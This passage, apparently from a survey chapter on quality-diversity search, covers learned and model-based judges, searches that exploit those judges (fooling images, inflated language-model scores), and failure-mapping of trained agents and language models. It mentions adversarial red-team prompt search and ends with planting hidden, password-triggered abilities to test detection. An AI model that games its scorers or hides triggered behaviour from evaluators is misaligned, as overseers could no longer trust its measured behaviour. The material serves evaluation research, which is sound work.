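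All branches of the tree still learn from the same data. Etcheverry and colleagues recorded only the final image after 200 steps to keep the study manageable. A creature that glides across the grid and one that stays in place can look identical in that image, and more splits would not reliably separate them. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), a later study of Lenia, looked for patterns that move. Its hand-chosen descriptor was a position on the grid, and its scoring also favored patterns that stay compact instead of spreading or dying out.

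## People and foundation models as judges of difference

A descriptor learned by compression records whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what people care about. Alternatively, behaviors can be compared by a person or by a model trained on pictures, labels or text that people produced. Many recent systems use a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks.

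### Image classes as cells

Picbreeder, the website where people bred the skull picture, relied on its visitors to notice promising pictures. In *Innovation Engines* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune replaced the visitors with a neural network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. For each evolved picture, the network outputs its confidence that the picture shows each kind of object. MAP-Elites keeps one cell per kind and uses the network's confidence as the fitness. A new picture replaces the current elite in every cell where it scores higher.

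Suppose the elite for "lighthouse" has a confidence of 0.60 and the elite for "candle" has 0.30. A mutant that scores 0.50 as a lighthouse and 0.35 as a candle replaces the candle elite but not the lighthouse elite. A lineage of pictures can therefore start as lighthouses and end as candles.

With a trained image classifier, nobody has to write a formula for what a candle looks like. The classifier can also be useful outside the data it was trained on. *Creative generation of 3D objects with deep learning* used a network trained only on flat images to guide the evolution of solid objects, and many of the results were recognizable. But the list of classes is fixed, so a striking picture of something not on the list has no cell of its own in the archive.

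### Which two of three are more alike

People may struggle to name what distinguishes two behaviors but still see which of them is more like a third. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, build a descriptor from such comparisons. The judge receives a reference item and two others, and picks the one more similar to the reference. A program extracts features from each item, and an adjustable linear formula reduces them to a short code z. Training adjusts the formula to minimize

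L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z₁ is the code of the reference, z₂ that of the item the judge picked, z₃ that of the other item, D a distance and m a chosen margin.

Suppose m = 1, the picked item is 3 units from the reference, and the other item is 2 units from it. The loss is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so training moves the codes. Once the distances are 1.5 and 2.5, the loss is 1 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0, and this comparison no longer changes the codes.

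MAP-Elites uses the finished codes as descriptors. The first comparisons involve random solutions, which are mostly poor, so the method regularly collects new comparisons of solutions in the archive, retrains the formula and re-sorts the archive.

Ding and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm and a robot in a maze. The table shows what percentage of the hand-coded position cells each method reached at any time, and what percentage its final archive still covered. AURORA is the unsupervised comparison.

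| Source of the descriptor | Arm: whole search | Arm: final archive | Maze: whole search | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded position | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| Comparisons, updated during the search | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| Comparisons, collected only at the start | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| AURORA, autoencoder retrained during the search | 63.2 | 18.9 | 46.7 | 22.8 |

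The search with updated comparisons reached nearly as many positions as the hand-coded one, but in the maze its final archive covered only about half of them. That archive's QD-score was 22.5, slightly lower than the 23.7 of the version without updates.

In these two tests, a program rather than a person compared the robots. It generated its answers from the final positions, the same descriptor that Ding and colleagues used to measure the results, while AURORA received no such answers. The experiment shows that comparisons can convey a descriptor the judge already has, but not whether people watching robots would notice differences that an expert's descriptor omits. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar method and reports that its descriptors matched human requirements much better than ones learned from data alone.

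A third experiment is closer to real human judgment. It searched for varied pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and measured their differences with DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgments of image similarity. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", one learned axis roughly followed the bear's size and another ran from rocky to green landscapes, although nobody had specified either. In a blind study, people rated the resulting sets of pictures as more varied in 66.7% of answers, and favored sets of random pictures selected for matching the prompt in 24.8%. This is better evidence than DreamSim's own diversity scores, because DreamSim had guided the search.

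### Attributes that a person names

A language model can judge any attribute that a person can describe in a question. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used this to collect short stories about a spy and a politician. The model receives a story and a question, such as whether the ending is happy or tragic. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers determine the story's position on an axis from 0 to 1. The story's fitness is computed the same way, from a yes-or-no question about its quality.

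The axis has 20 cells of unequal width, because equal steps in probability didn't correspond to equal steps in meaning. One cell runs from 0.2 to 0.5, while the last covers only 0.995 to 1. Bradley and colleagues chose these widths partly by reading the texts, so human judgment also shaped the scale.

For poems, GPT-4 picked the closest of five genres and five tones, which gave 25 cells, and rated quality from 1 to 10. A search that rewrote archived poems for 200 rounds reached a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 separately generated poems. It left some cells empty, including some for limericks, until the researchers put a target genre and tone into each request. But requesting a new poem of a random genre and tone each time, without rewriting earlier ones, then scored about as well. If the writing model understands the names of the cells, a user can ask for each kind directly. (With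 an older version of GPT-4, the rewriting search still did better.)

A search over named attributes also does not reward variation in attributes nobody named. When the axis was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and left the interaction between the two characters underdeveloped. Likewise, an axis for genre does not reward variation between first-person and third-person narration.

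### Which tasks are interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as a judge to choose what an agent practices, and has no grid of behaviors. The model receives a list of candidate tasks, a list of tasks the agent already does well and a description of the environment. It labels each candidate interesting or boring, and the program multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001. A second rule favors tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since these are neither too easy nor too hard.

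The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting the same material several times, along with 1,023 that the agent always failed. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| Way of choosing tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
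|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Changing success rate | 55 | 9 |
| Changing success rate and the judge | 82 | 14 |

The agent learned more tasks overall when it mostly practiced the interesting ones, probably because collecting one piece of wood teaches most of what it needs to collect five.

An oracle that supplied the correct labels did hardly any better than the language model. The model had therefore reproduced the designers' idea of what was interesting, at least for this list. It also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks or rewordings of the same task. In all these tests, people had decided beforehand which answers were correct.

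### Novelty without named axes

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, drop both the grid and the list of attributes. Their foundation model writes policies as computer programs for two opposing sides, such as a pursuer and an evader. A new program goes through four steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns its code into 64 numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers.
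2. The system retrieves the archived programs with the closest numbers.
3. The foundation model receives the new program and these neighbors, and decides whether the new one is truly novel.
4. A novel program enters the archive. Any other program has to outperform its nearest neighbor, which it then replaces.

Dharna and colleagues call this a "dimensionless" version of MAP-Elites. Nobody picks the axes, and the judge can draw on distinctions that haven't yet appeared in the run's data. They give the toxicity of glow-in-the-dark venom as an example. In the pursuit game, the method produced policies based on simple rules, tree search and reinforcement learning, and the best ones beat strong human-designed strategies.

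*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) had already applied a similar check to tasks, comparing each new one with the most similar tasks in its archive, and Automated Capability Discovery does the same for questions that test a trained model. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) extends the approach to recommendations. Each entry combines an item from a fixed list, such as a company to buy, with a written reason for choosing it. GPT-5.6 receives the buyer's profile, the new entry and its three nearest neighbors, and classifies the new entry as novel or not novel. Novel entries enter the archive regardless of quality. The others must win a comparison with their nearest neighbor, and the prompt for that comparison doesn't reveal which of the two is new.

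QD-Rec had the best average quality in most tests that GPT-5.6 scored. In the children's book tests, which used real readers' star ratings, the full method and two simpler versions all averaged between 4.08 and 4.19 out of 5. These similar averages are only weak evidence against the method, because readers rated the books and not the written reasons.

QD-Rec is meant partly to find several reasons for choosing the same item, but no final archive of the full method contained any item twice. Its selection rule favors items unlike those already stored, so these archives hardly test whether the judge can distinguish two reasons for the same choice.

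### Axes written by a model

A language model can also write the descriptors, the fitness measures and the test of success. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) give GPT-4o a task in plain language and a list of quantities that the simulator reports. Before the search starts, the model writes code for a test of success and three fitness measures. The program keeps the fitness measure that yields the most successes in a short trial. For the descriptors, the model writes code for several things to measure and several moments at which to measure them. One combination might be the gripper's position when it first touches the object. Each combination gets its own grid, and every new motion competes in all of them.

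The robot arm had to grasp a mug, turn on a tap, open a drawer and slide a mug. The method found more successful motions on average than MAP-Elites did with a single hand-written descriptor. But a model had also written the method's fitness measure and success test, whereas experts wrote the baseline's, and the method used several grids instead of one. Garrabé and colleagues didn't test several hand-written descriptors together, so the extra grids may explain much of the advantage. They expect that in longer runs MAP-Elites would cover the hand-written descriptor's space better than their method does.

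A search can also gain axes partway through. Bradley and colleagues started some story searches with one axis, either genre or ending, and added the other after 1,000 of 2,000 rounds. The final QD-scores on the two-axis map approached those of searches that used both axes throughout, and were significantly higher than those of searches with one axis. Replacing the first axis with the second was less reliable, and helped only when the search switched from ending to genre.

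People had chosen both axes beforehand, so this experiment tested only whether a search can use an axis added late. Bradley and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose the axes, but the experiment did not test whether its proposals would keep making the results more varied.

### Beyond the designer's list

Similarity judgments and novelty checks can pick up differences that no one listed in advance. For example, a judge can tell that two pictures of bears differ even if no one has named the difference. An image judge no longer needs a fixed set of classes. Ishida and colleagues cite a 2026 replication of Picbreeder in which Earle and colleagues replaced the human visitors with vision-language models, which process both pictures and text.

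Like a learned descriptor, a judge can respond only to differences in its input. Garrabé and colleagues used a simulator interface that reports positions, angles and contacts but not forces, so a gentle grip and a crushing one may look the same. Similarly, GPT-4 could invent unlimited tasks for OMNI in a simulated kitchen, but a program had to be able to check each one using properties such as whether an object was open or sliced.

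A judge that reads code, as in the pursuit game, has different limits. It can count two programs as different because they use different algorithms, even if both drive a car along the same path. It could also spot a routine for pushing crates that no run has ever triggered, although someone would still have to test the routine with a crate. A language model can't read the weights of a neural network as it reads a program, so this approach wouldn't work for a policy stored as weights.

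The judge is also limited by its training. A language model has learned which distinctions people write about, and textbooks already cover the ones that appeared in the pursuit game, such as tree search versus reinforcement learning. OMNI's judge matched labels that people had already chosen. These results show that a model can recover distinctions people already draw. To test whether it can find others, researchers could list every difference they expect before the search, then check whether the judge identifies real differences that are not on the list.

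### How much judges disagree

Bradley et al. had six co-authors and colleagues label texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text, and each chose one of three labels, such as happy ending, tragic ending or neither. The two agreed on 73% of the texts, and the language model agreed with a given person at the same rate. The model's agreement rose to 82% on texts where the two people agreed, and to 95% where they also agreed that the text wasn't neutral.

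The model therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. But the 95% figure excludes the difficult cases. Disagreements often involved texts between neutral and one of the extremes, so the cells in those ranges are the least reliable.

The prompt also affects the judge. Adding two, four or eight worked examples to the judge's instructions reduced its agreement with people on story genre from 80% to between 50% and 67%. But people rated the stories produced with four or eight examples higher, at about 4 out of 5 instead of 3.4. The samples were too small to establish which prompt is best, but they do show that better stories can come with less accurate labels.

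People also rated the search as a whole less favorably than the model did. By the model's scores, the quality-diversity search significantly outperformed every baseline. When people scored a sample of the texts for quality and variety, the search got 0.772 and repeated use of one fixed prompt got 0.767.

Systems that compare each new entry with its neighbors also depend on the embedding model that finds those neighbors. Ishida and colleagues repeated one case from each of their four domains with a different embedding model. The same methods came first for quality and archive size, but the diversity figures changed greatly. In one marketing case, QD-Rec's diversity rose from 0.199 to 0.470. These were single runs, but a change that large means diversity figures from different embedding models aren't comparable.

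### Searches that exploit the judge

A search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps those the judge scores highest will also keep some that the judge scored highly by mistake. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used MAP-Elites with an image recognizer as the judge, as *Innovation Engines* did. The search produced pictures that people couldn't recognize but that the network assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. An archive's lighthouse cell could therefore have a nearly perfect score but hold a picture that looks nothing like a lighthouse. Retraining didn't easily solve the problem, since networks that recognize handwritten digits could still be fooled after training on such pictures with the correct label.

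Bradley and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with their stories. The language model's quality scores generally correlated with people's ratings, but not for scores between 0.995 and 1. The search had probably found phrasings that the model rated highly but readers did not.

Some searches started from examples written by people and others from texts that a model generated without examples. The language model gave both kinds of search comparable QD-scores, but on the human version of the score, the first kind received 0.772 and the second only 0.383.

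Embedding similarity was a simpler judge than a language model, but easier to exploit. Bradley and colleagues scored opinion pieces by how close their embeddings were to that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The top-scoring texts ended up very similar to the phrase itself. In one comparison, people rated the resulting texts 1.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts from a search that used the language model as judge.

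Mistaking near copies for novel entries causes a different kind of damage, because a novel entry doesn't have to outperform an existing one to join the archive. If a judge wrongly calls 5% of near copies novel, 1,000 near copies will add about 50 entries. The archive then grows and looks more varied the longer the search runs, even if the search finds nothing new.

Bradley and colleagues suggest combining several models as judges, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Ishida and colleagues used different model families for the writer and the judge, to keep the judge from favoring text like its own. Neither measure helps with mistakes that all the models share, and these might be common among models trained on much the same text. People have to inspect some of the entries to find such mistakes, including entries with ordinary scores.

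## Mapping one trained agent

To map what one finished robot or language model does, a tester freezes its parameters and varies something else, such as its starting situation, its task or the command that steers it. If π is the agent and x is what varies, the quality-diversity problem becomes

for every b in B, find the x with the highest F(π, x) among those with desc(π, x) = b.

F measures whatever the tester wants to find. This is often failure, such as a collision or a long delay, so the elite in a cell is the situation in which the agent does worst.

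A map of failures shows the worst case in each cell. Suppose an agent fails in one of the 1,000 situations in one cell and in all 1,000 in another. After a thorough search, both cells hold a failure and look the same. The map doesn't show how often the agent will fail in ordinary use.

### Mistakes on a football field

Failure alone can be a poor fitness measure. If a striker has the ball in front of an empty goal, any defense will concede, so conceding there reveals nothing about a particular team. Regret avoids this problem by measuring how much worse the tested agent does than the best possible policy would in the same situation.

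In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) built MADRID, a search based on this idea. They tested TiZero, a team of agents trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. Each situation is described by 42 numbers, the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The game controls the goalkeepers. MADRID shifts these positions at random and runs the game for 128 steps or until someone scores. A full match lasts 3,000 steps.

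Nobody has a perfect football policy, so MADRID uses 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. Let V(A, B) be 1 if team A scores, −1 if team B scores and 0 if neither does. The estimated regret is

V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

with each term averaged over four runs. Both terms start from the same positions and have TiZero as the opponent. Suppose the reference policy scores in three runs and nobody scores in the fourth, for an average of 0.75. In the same position, TiZero concedes once and otherwise nobody scores, for an average of −0.25. The estimated regret is then 1, out of a possible 2. A perfect policy would do at least as well as the reference, so apart from chance the true regret can't be lower than this.

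The researchers divided the field into a grid of 160 cells by the ball's position, which separates attack from defense at either end. Each reference policy has its own grid, making 8,160 cells in total.

In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. In about 70%, the reference policy scored. Average regret in random situations was slightly below zero because TiZero was usually the stronger team. A version that kept the archive but generated every new situation from scratch did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind because it didn't build on situations it had already found.

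Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the situations with the highest regret and identified several weaknesses:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick.
- It shot into its own goal without being forced to.
- Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who ran slowly with the ball could get past three defenders.
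- It shot from narrow angles where the reference policy first moved toward the middle.
- It kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance to score.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists the poor finishing and the confusion about offside among previously unnoticed weaknesses. No axis of the map measured either one. The map showed high-regret situations all over the field, but people had to watch the play to see what was going wrong.

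Each regret estimate comes from only a few runs, and the archive keeps the highest, so it will overstate TiZero's regret in some situations, as any noisy archive would. A more basic limit is that regret can't reveal a weakness that all the reference policies share. If none of the 51 can head the ball, a situation that requires a header gives no regret. This is a concern because 48 of them are earlier versions of TiZero. The other three are bots, and they show why references from elsewhere are useful. Even the easiest bot regularly passed to better-placed players, which made TiZero's reluctance to pass stand out.

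### A bottle behind a bottle

Other tests include a simulated person in the situation. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tests a program for shared control of a robot arm. A user steers the arm with a joystick toward one of several bottles on a table. The robot has to infer from the joystick which bottle the user wants, and it helps by moving toward that bottle by itself.

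The search varied the positions of the bottles and the simulated user's path. The user moved toward the chosen bottle through five points on a straight line, and the search could move each point up to five centimeters to the side. Fitness was the time the arm took to reach the correct bottle, with a limit of ten seconds.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose the axes based on what they expected would confuse the robot. The first was the distance from the chosen bottle to the nearest other one. The second was either how far the user strayed from the straight path or how rational the user appeared, estimated from the joystick inputs. They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimizer that looks for a single worst case. Each search tried 10,000 scenarios, and the table gives the average share of cells filled over five runs.

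| Axes | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance and straying, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and straying, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

Many of the failures occurred where the researchers expected them, among users who strayed a long way. But the arm also ran out of time in cells where the user steered almost perfectly. When the researchers replayed one of these scenarios, one bottle stood close behind the other, and the arm stopped at the front bottle on its way to the back one.

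They traced the fault to two causes. The program assigned a constant cost to distant bottles and a falling cost to a bottle within a certain range. As the arm passed the front bottle, that bottle's cost suddenly became much lower than the other's, and the program's confidence that the user wanted it rose. At the same time, the simulated user pushed the joystick less as the arm neared the next point on the path, so the robot's movement could cancel the push. After the researchers removed the falling part of the cost, the arm reached the right bottle. They also found that a user who pushed as hard as possible could always free the arm, so the fault makes the user push against the robot but doesn't make the task impossible. They reproduced several of the scenarios with a real arm and joystick.

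Fontaine and Nikolaidis found this fault because the map showed long times where they had expected short ones, even though the alignment of the bottles wasn't an axis. They suggest making alignment an axis in a later search. More generally, they recommend starting with some axes, looking at the failures, and turning the lessons into new axes. The search can lead to a new descriptor this way, but a person has to understand the replay first.

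### Predicting the agent instead of running it

Every scenario in these searches needs at least one simulation. One search for shared-control failures took about 20 minutes with 100 simulations running at a time, and more complex simulators are far slower. DSAGE (Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments) reduces the number of simulations needed by training a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict how the agent will behave in a generated level. The search can then try many levels on the surrogate and run the real agent only in the promising ones. Those runs also provide training data for the surrogate. As in the other methods here, people choose the axes. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) uses surrogates for scenarios in which people work with robots.

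Suppose a surrogate checks 100,000 levels and passes 1,000 on to the simulator, saving 99% of the simulations. The simulator will correct any false predictions of failure, but a level where the surrogate misses a failure will probably never be simulated, so nobody learns about the failure. Such misses are most likely in levels unlike those the surrogate has trained on, which may be where the agent behaves in ways nobody expects.

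### Searching the commands of one controller

A tester can also keep the situation fixed and vary the agent's instructions. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, from September 2026, does this with a controller trained in advance on recorded movements. Besides the robot's state, the controller receives a command z, a list of 50 numbers. Training produces a set of features φ(s) that describe a state s, and a way of acting for each command that aims for states where

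φ(s) · z

is high. A command therefore works like a list of weights for a reward. If one feature measured speed and another measured height, the command (1, 0) would ask for speed and (1, 1) for both, although learned features are rarely so easy to interpret. For a reward r that someone has written down, the program can calculate a suitable command directly, by finding the z for which φ(s) · z comes closest to r(s) on average.

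The archive stores commands. The program mutates a command, runs the frozen controller with it, and files the command by what the robot did. A filled cell means that this one controller already produces the behavior when given the stored command, even if nobody would have thought to try it. Classical searches for the same tasks have to adjust the roughly 20,000 weights of a separate network for every cell.

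The researchers chose descriptors for each robot. For simulated walkers, they used each foot's contact with the ground. For a four-legged robot in a maze, they used either its position or its foot contacts. For an arm that handles a cube, they used the cube's position, the grip style or the angles of two wrist joints. Each archive had 2,500 cells, and each search ran for 200,000 episodes. The table gives QD-scores for some of the tasks, and its last column shows the results of searching through commands with CMA-ME.

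| Task and descriptor | MAP-Elites on weights | PGA-MAP-Elites on weights | CMA-ME on commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, forward speed, foot contact | 15,253 | 13,081 | 15,986 |
| Maze robot, low energy use, robot's position | 6 | 22 | 3,657 |
| Arm, low energy use, cube's horizontal position | 0 | 0 | 5,368 |
| Arm, pick and place, wrist angles | 305 | 680 | 1,953 |

Searching through commands made little difference for the walker but a very large difference for the maze robot and the arm. Random changes to a network's weights almost never make an arm grasp a cube, while many commands do. The advantage is much smaller for wrist angles than for the cube's position, so the paper's general claim that the older methods fell to near zero on the hard tasks is too strong.

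The commands also benefit from training that the networks in the middle columns didn't have. To test this, the researchers started MAP-Elites from networks trained on the same recordings. These networks scored only 3 on the cube's horizontal position, so access to the data alone doesn't explain the difference.

Coverage depends heavily on what those recordings contain. For the maze robot, the recordings mixed random movement with expert runs, and the score fell steadily as the share of expert data rose. Experts take a few good routes, so a controller trained on their runs learns fewer ways to move. A controller trained only on recordings from the lower left of the maze still did much better than CMA-ME on weights, perhaps because it had learned how to move the robot's legs.

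The walker's score fell from 16,471 to 5,654 when the recordings used as training data came from an earlier quality-diversity search instead of a method that seeks out unfamiliar states. In the maze, the difference was too small to interpret. The researchers attribute the drop to the quality-diversity search spending much of its time refining behaviors it already has, and to its descriptor, which determines in advance which kinds of differences the data will emphasize.

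An empty cell in such an archive may thus be due to the recordings, the learned features or the search. The researchers acknowledge that the search cannot find behaviors outside what the frozen controller has learned. They did not measure how much the behaviors they found differ from the recorded ones, so some elites may be close copies of recorded movements.

### One language model sets tasks for another

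For a language model, a written task takes the place of the situation. Some searches still fix the axes: Rainbow Teaming, for example, sorts its adversarial prompts by preset categories of risk and styles of attack. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let a model decide what to test. One model, the proposer, invents tasks for another, the subject. The two can also be the same model. Each round works as follows:

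1. The proposer sees some of the tasks in the archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new kind of task as a short program, with two examples, instructions and a scoring rule. If code can't check the answer, the rule calls a judge based on GPT-4o.
3. It sees how the subject does and can revise the task up to five times, to fix errors or change the difficulty.
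4. GPT-4o compares the task with its five nearest neighbors in the archive and rejects it if it is not "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts an accepted task five times. Success in at least 60% of the attempts counts as a capability, and the archive keeps failures too.

New tasks don't replace old ones, so the archive keeps growing, as it does in novelty search. Nobody chooses the archive's axes, although the instructions for the novelty check mention topic, difficulty, the ability tested and whether the subject succeeded.

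With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty check. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, music, legal texts and humor. GPT-4o succeeded at every task in the legal group but only 54.8% of those in advanced mathematics. The search cost about $450, or about 34 cents per task kept.

These results describe models from 2024, which failed some simple tasks. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Models from 2026 may not make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues named reasoning models, which were new at the time, as the next ones to test.

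### Checking the tasks and the scores

Lu and colleagues paid people who had used language models to review the tasks from the GPT-4o search. The reviewers found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and the automatic scores agreed with them at an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines two shares: how many of the answers that the judge passes are right, and how many of the right answers it passes. For example, shares of 82% and 90% give

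2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90) = 0.86.

This figure needs careful interpretation because GPT-4o passed about 89% of the tasks overall. If people accept 80% of a set of answers, a judge that passes everything would have an ordinary F1 of 0.89. Lu and colleagues describe some of their F1 figures as class-balanced, which may correct for this effect.

The automatic scores are least reliable on the hardest tasks. GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder by the reviewers' estimates, but stayed about the same by the automatic scores. The judge was too generous more often than too strict. The reviewers had at most two minutes per task, so they may also have made mistakes on the hard ones.

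Even the hand-picked examples have problems. In one featured success, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three drawings. Read literally, the front view shows a four-unit square under a three-unit triangle, for a total height of seven units, but the side view gives a height of five. No object fits both drawings, yet GPT-4o's description of a pyramid counted as correct. In another, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle that the researchers describe as a new variant with 17 clues. The version in their appendix has 15 clues and closely matches the widely published puzzle about who owns the zebra, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.

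It was also hard to automate the search for surprises. Lu and colleagues asked the reviewers which results surprised them, but the reviewers marked about 37%, too many for a useful filter. GPT-4o couldn't reliably predict what people would find surprising either. Although the system can fill an archive without people, the researchers had to choose the surprising examples themselves.

### Whose abilities the map shows

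Lu and colleagues ran the GPT-4o search three more times with different random seeds, for 500 rounds each. In a plot, the tasks from the three runs covered roughly the same areas. They conclude that the method gives a stable "capability signature" of a model. But GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and was tested on them, so the agreement could come from either role. A proposer biased toward certain kinds of tasks would produce similar ones each time, whatever model it was testing.

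This is likely because the program computes each task's position on the map from a text with six entries, five of which the proposer writes: the task's name, its description, the ability it tests, its estimated difficulty and a sample instruction. Only the sixth, whether the subject succeeded, depends mainly on the subject.

Lu and colleagues also ran searches in which they changed one of the two models:

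| Proposer | Subject | Tasks kept from 5,000 rounds | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The kinds of task seem to depend much more on the proposer than on the subject. Changing the subject to Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, left them largely the same. But with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the proposer, nine of the 46 groups, containing 633 tasks in total, have "quantum" in their names, while none of the 52 groups from GPT-4o's two searches do. Each combination had only one full run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

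The subject's influence is clearer in the scores. When Llama 3 8B attempted the 1,330 tasks GPT-4o had proposed for itself, it did much worse than GPT-4o on those that needed several steps of reasoning, while the gap was smaller in creative writing. Both models faced the same tasks from the same proposer, so apart from scoring errors, this difference comes from the subjects. A user should therefore compare models on the same archive of tasks, but use several proposers to find more abilities, as Lu and colleagues recommend.

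The archive was still growing when the search stopped, with about 20% of new proposals passing the novelty check. This suggests that tasks making up roughly a fifth of the proposer's output were still missing from the archive. The estimate is only a rough guide because it assumes independent draws, while the proposer sees earlier tasks and tries to avoid them. It also covers only tasks that GPT-4o would propose, so the archive could miss an ability that GPT-4o would never test, even if no new proposals passed the check.

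### Looking for abilities that someone already knows about

The human reviews checked only the tasks that the system produced, so they can't show what it missed. Measuring that requires an agent with an ability or fault that is known independently of the search. One way to get one is for a team to train a language model to read a made-up cipher, then have a second team run the search without knowing about the cipher. Repeating this with many planted abilities would show what share of them the search finds.

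Two of the results come close to such a test, although nobody hid anything from the searchers. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also searched for failures in a simpler form of shared control, which blends the user's movement with the robot's. Earlier theoretical work had shown that blending can be unsafe near obstacles. If the user steers around the left side of an obstacle and the robot around the right, each path is safe, but the blend can run straight into it. The search found such collisions even with a nearly perfect user, which shows that it can recover a known fault, but the researchers had already put an obstacle in the scene.

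The other case is Llama 3 8B, which repeated the same two sentences on one logic puzzle until it ran out of space. Researchers already knew that small models do this. GPT-4o, which proposed the puzzle, couldn't have read about this version of Llama, which came out in July 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. But the puzzle only happened to trigger the repetition, and GPT-4o hadn't been looking for it.

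The chance of finding a planted ability depends on how often the proposer's tasks would use it. If one proposal in 1,000 did, a search of 5,000 independent rounds would almost certainly include one. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The task would also have to pass the novelty check and be scored correctly. An ability that appears only after a particular password would be far harder to find, because the proposer would have to include the password by accident.
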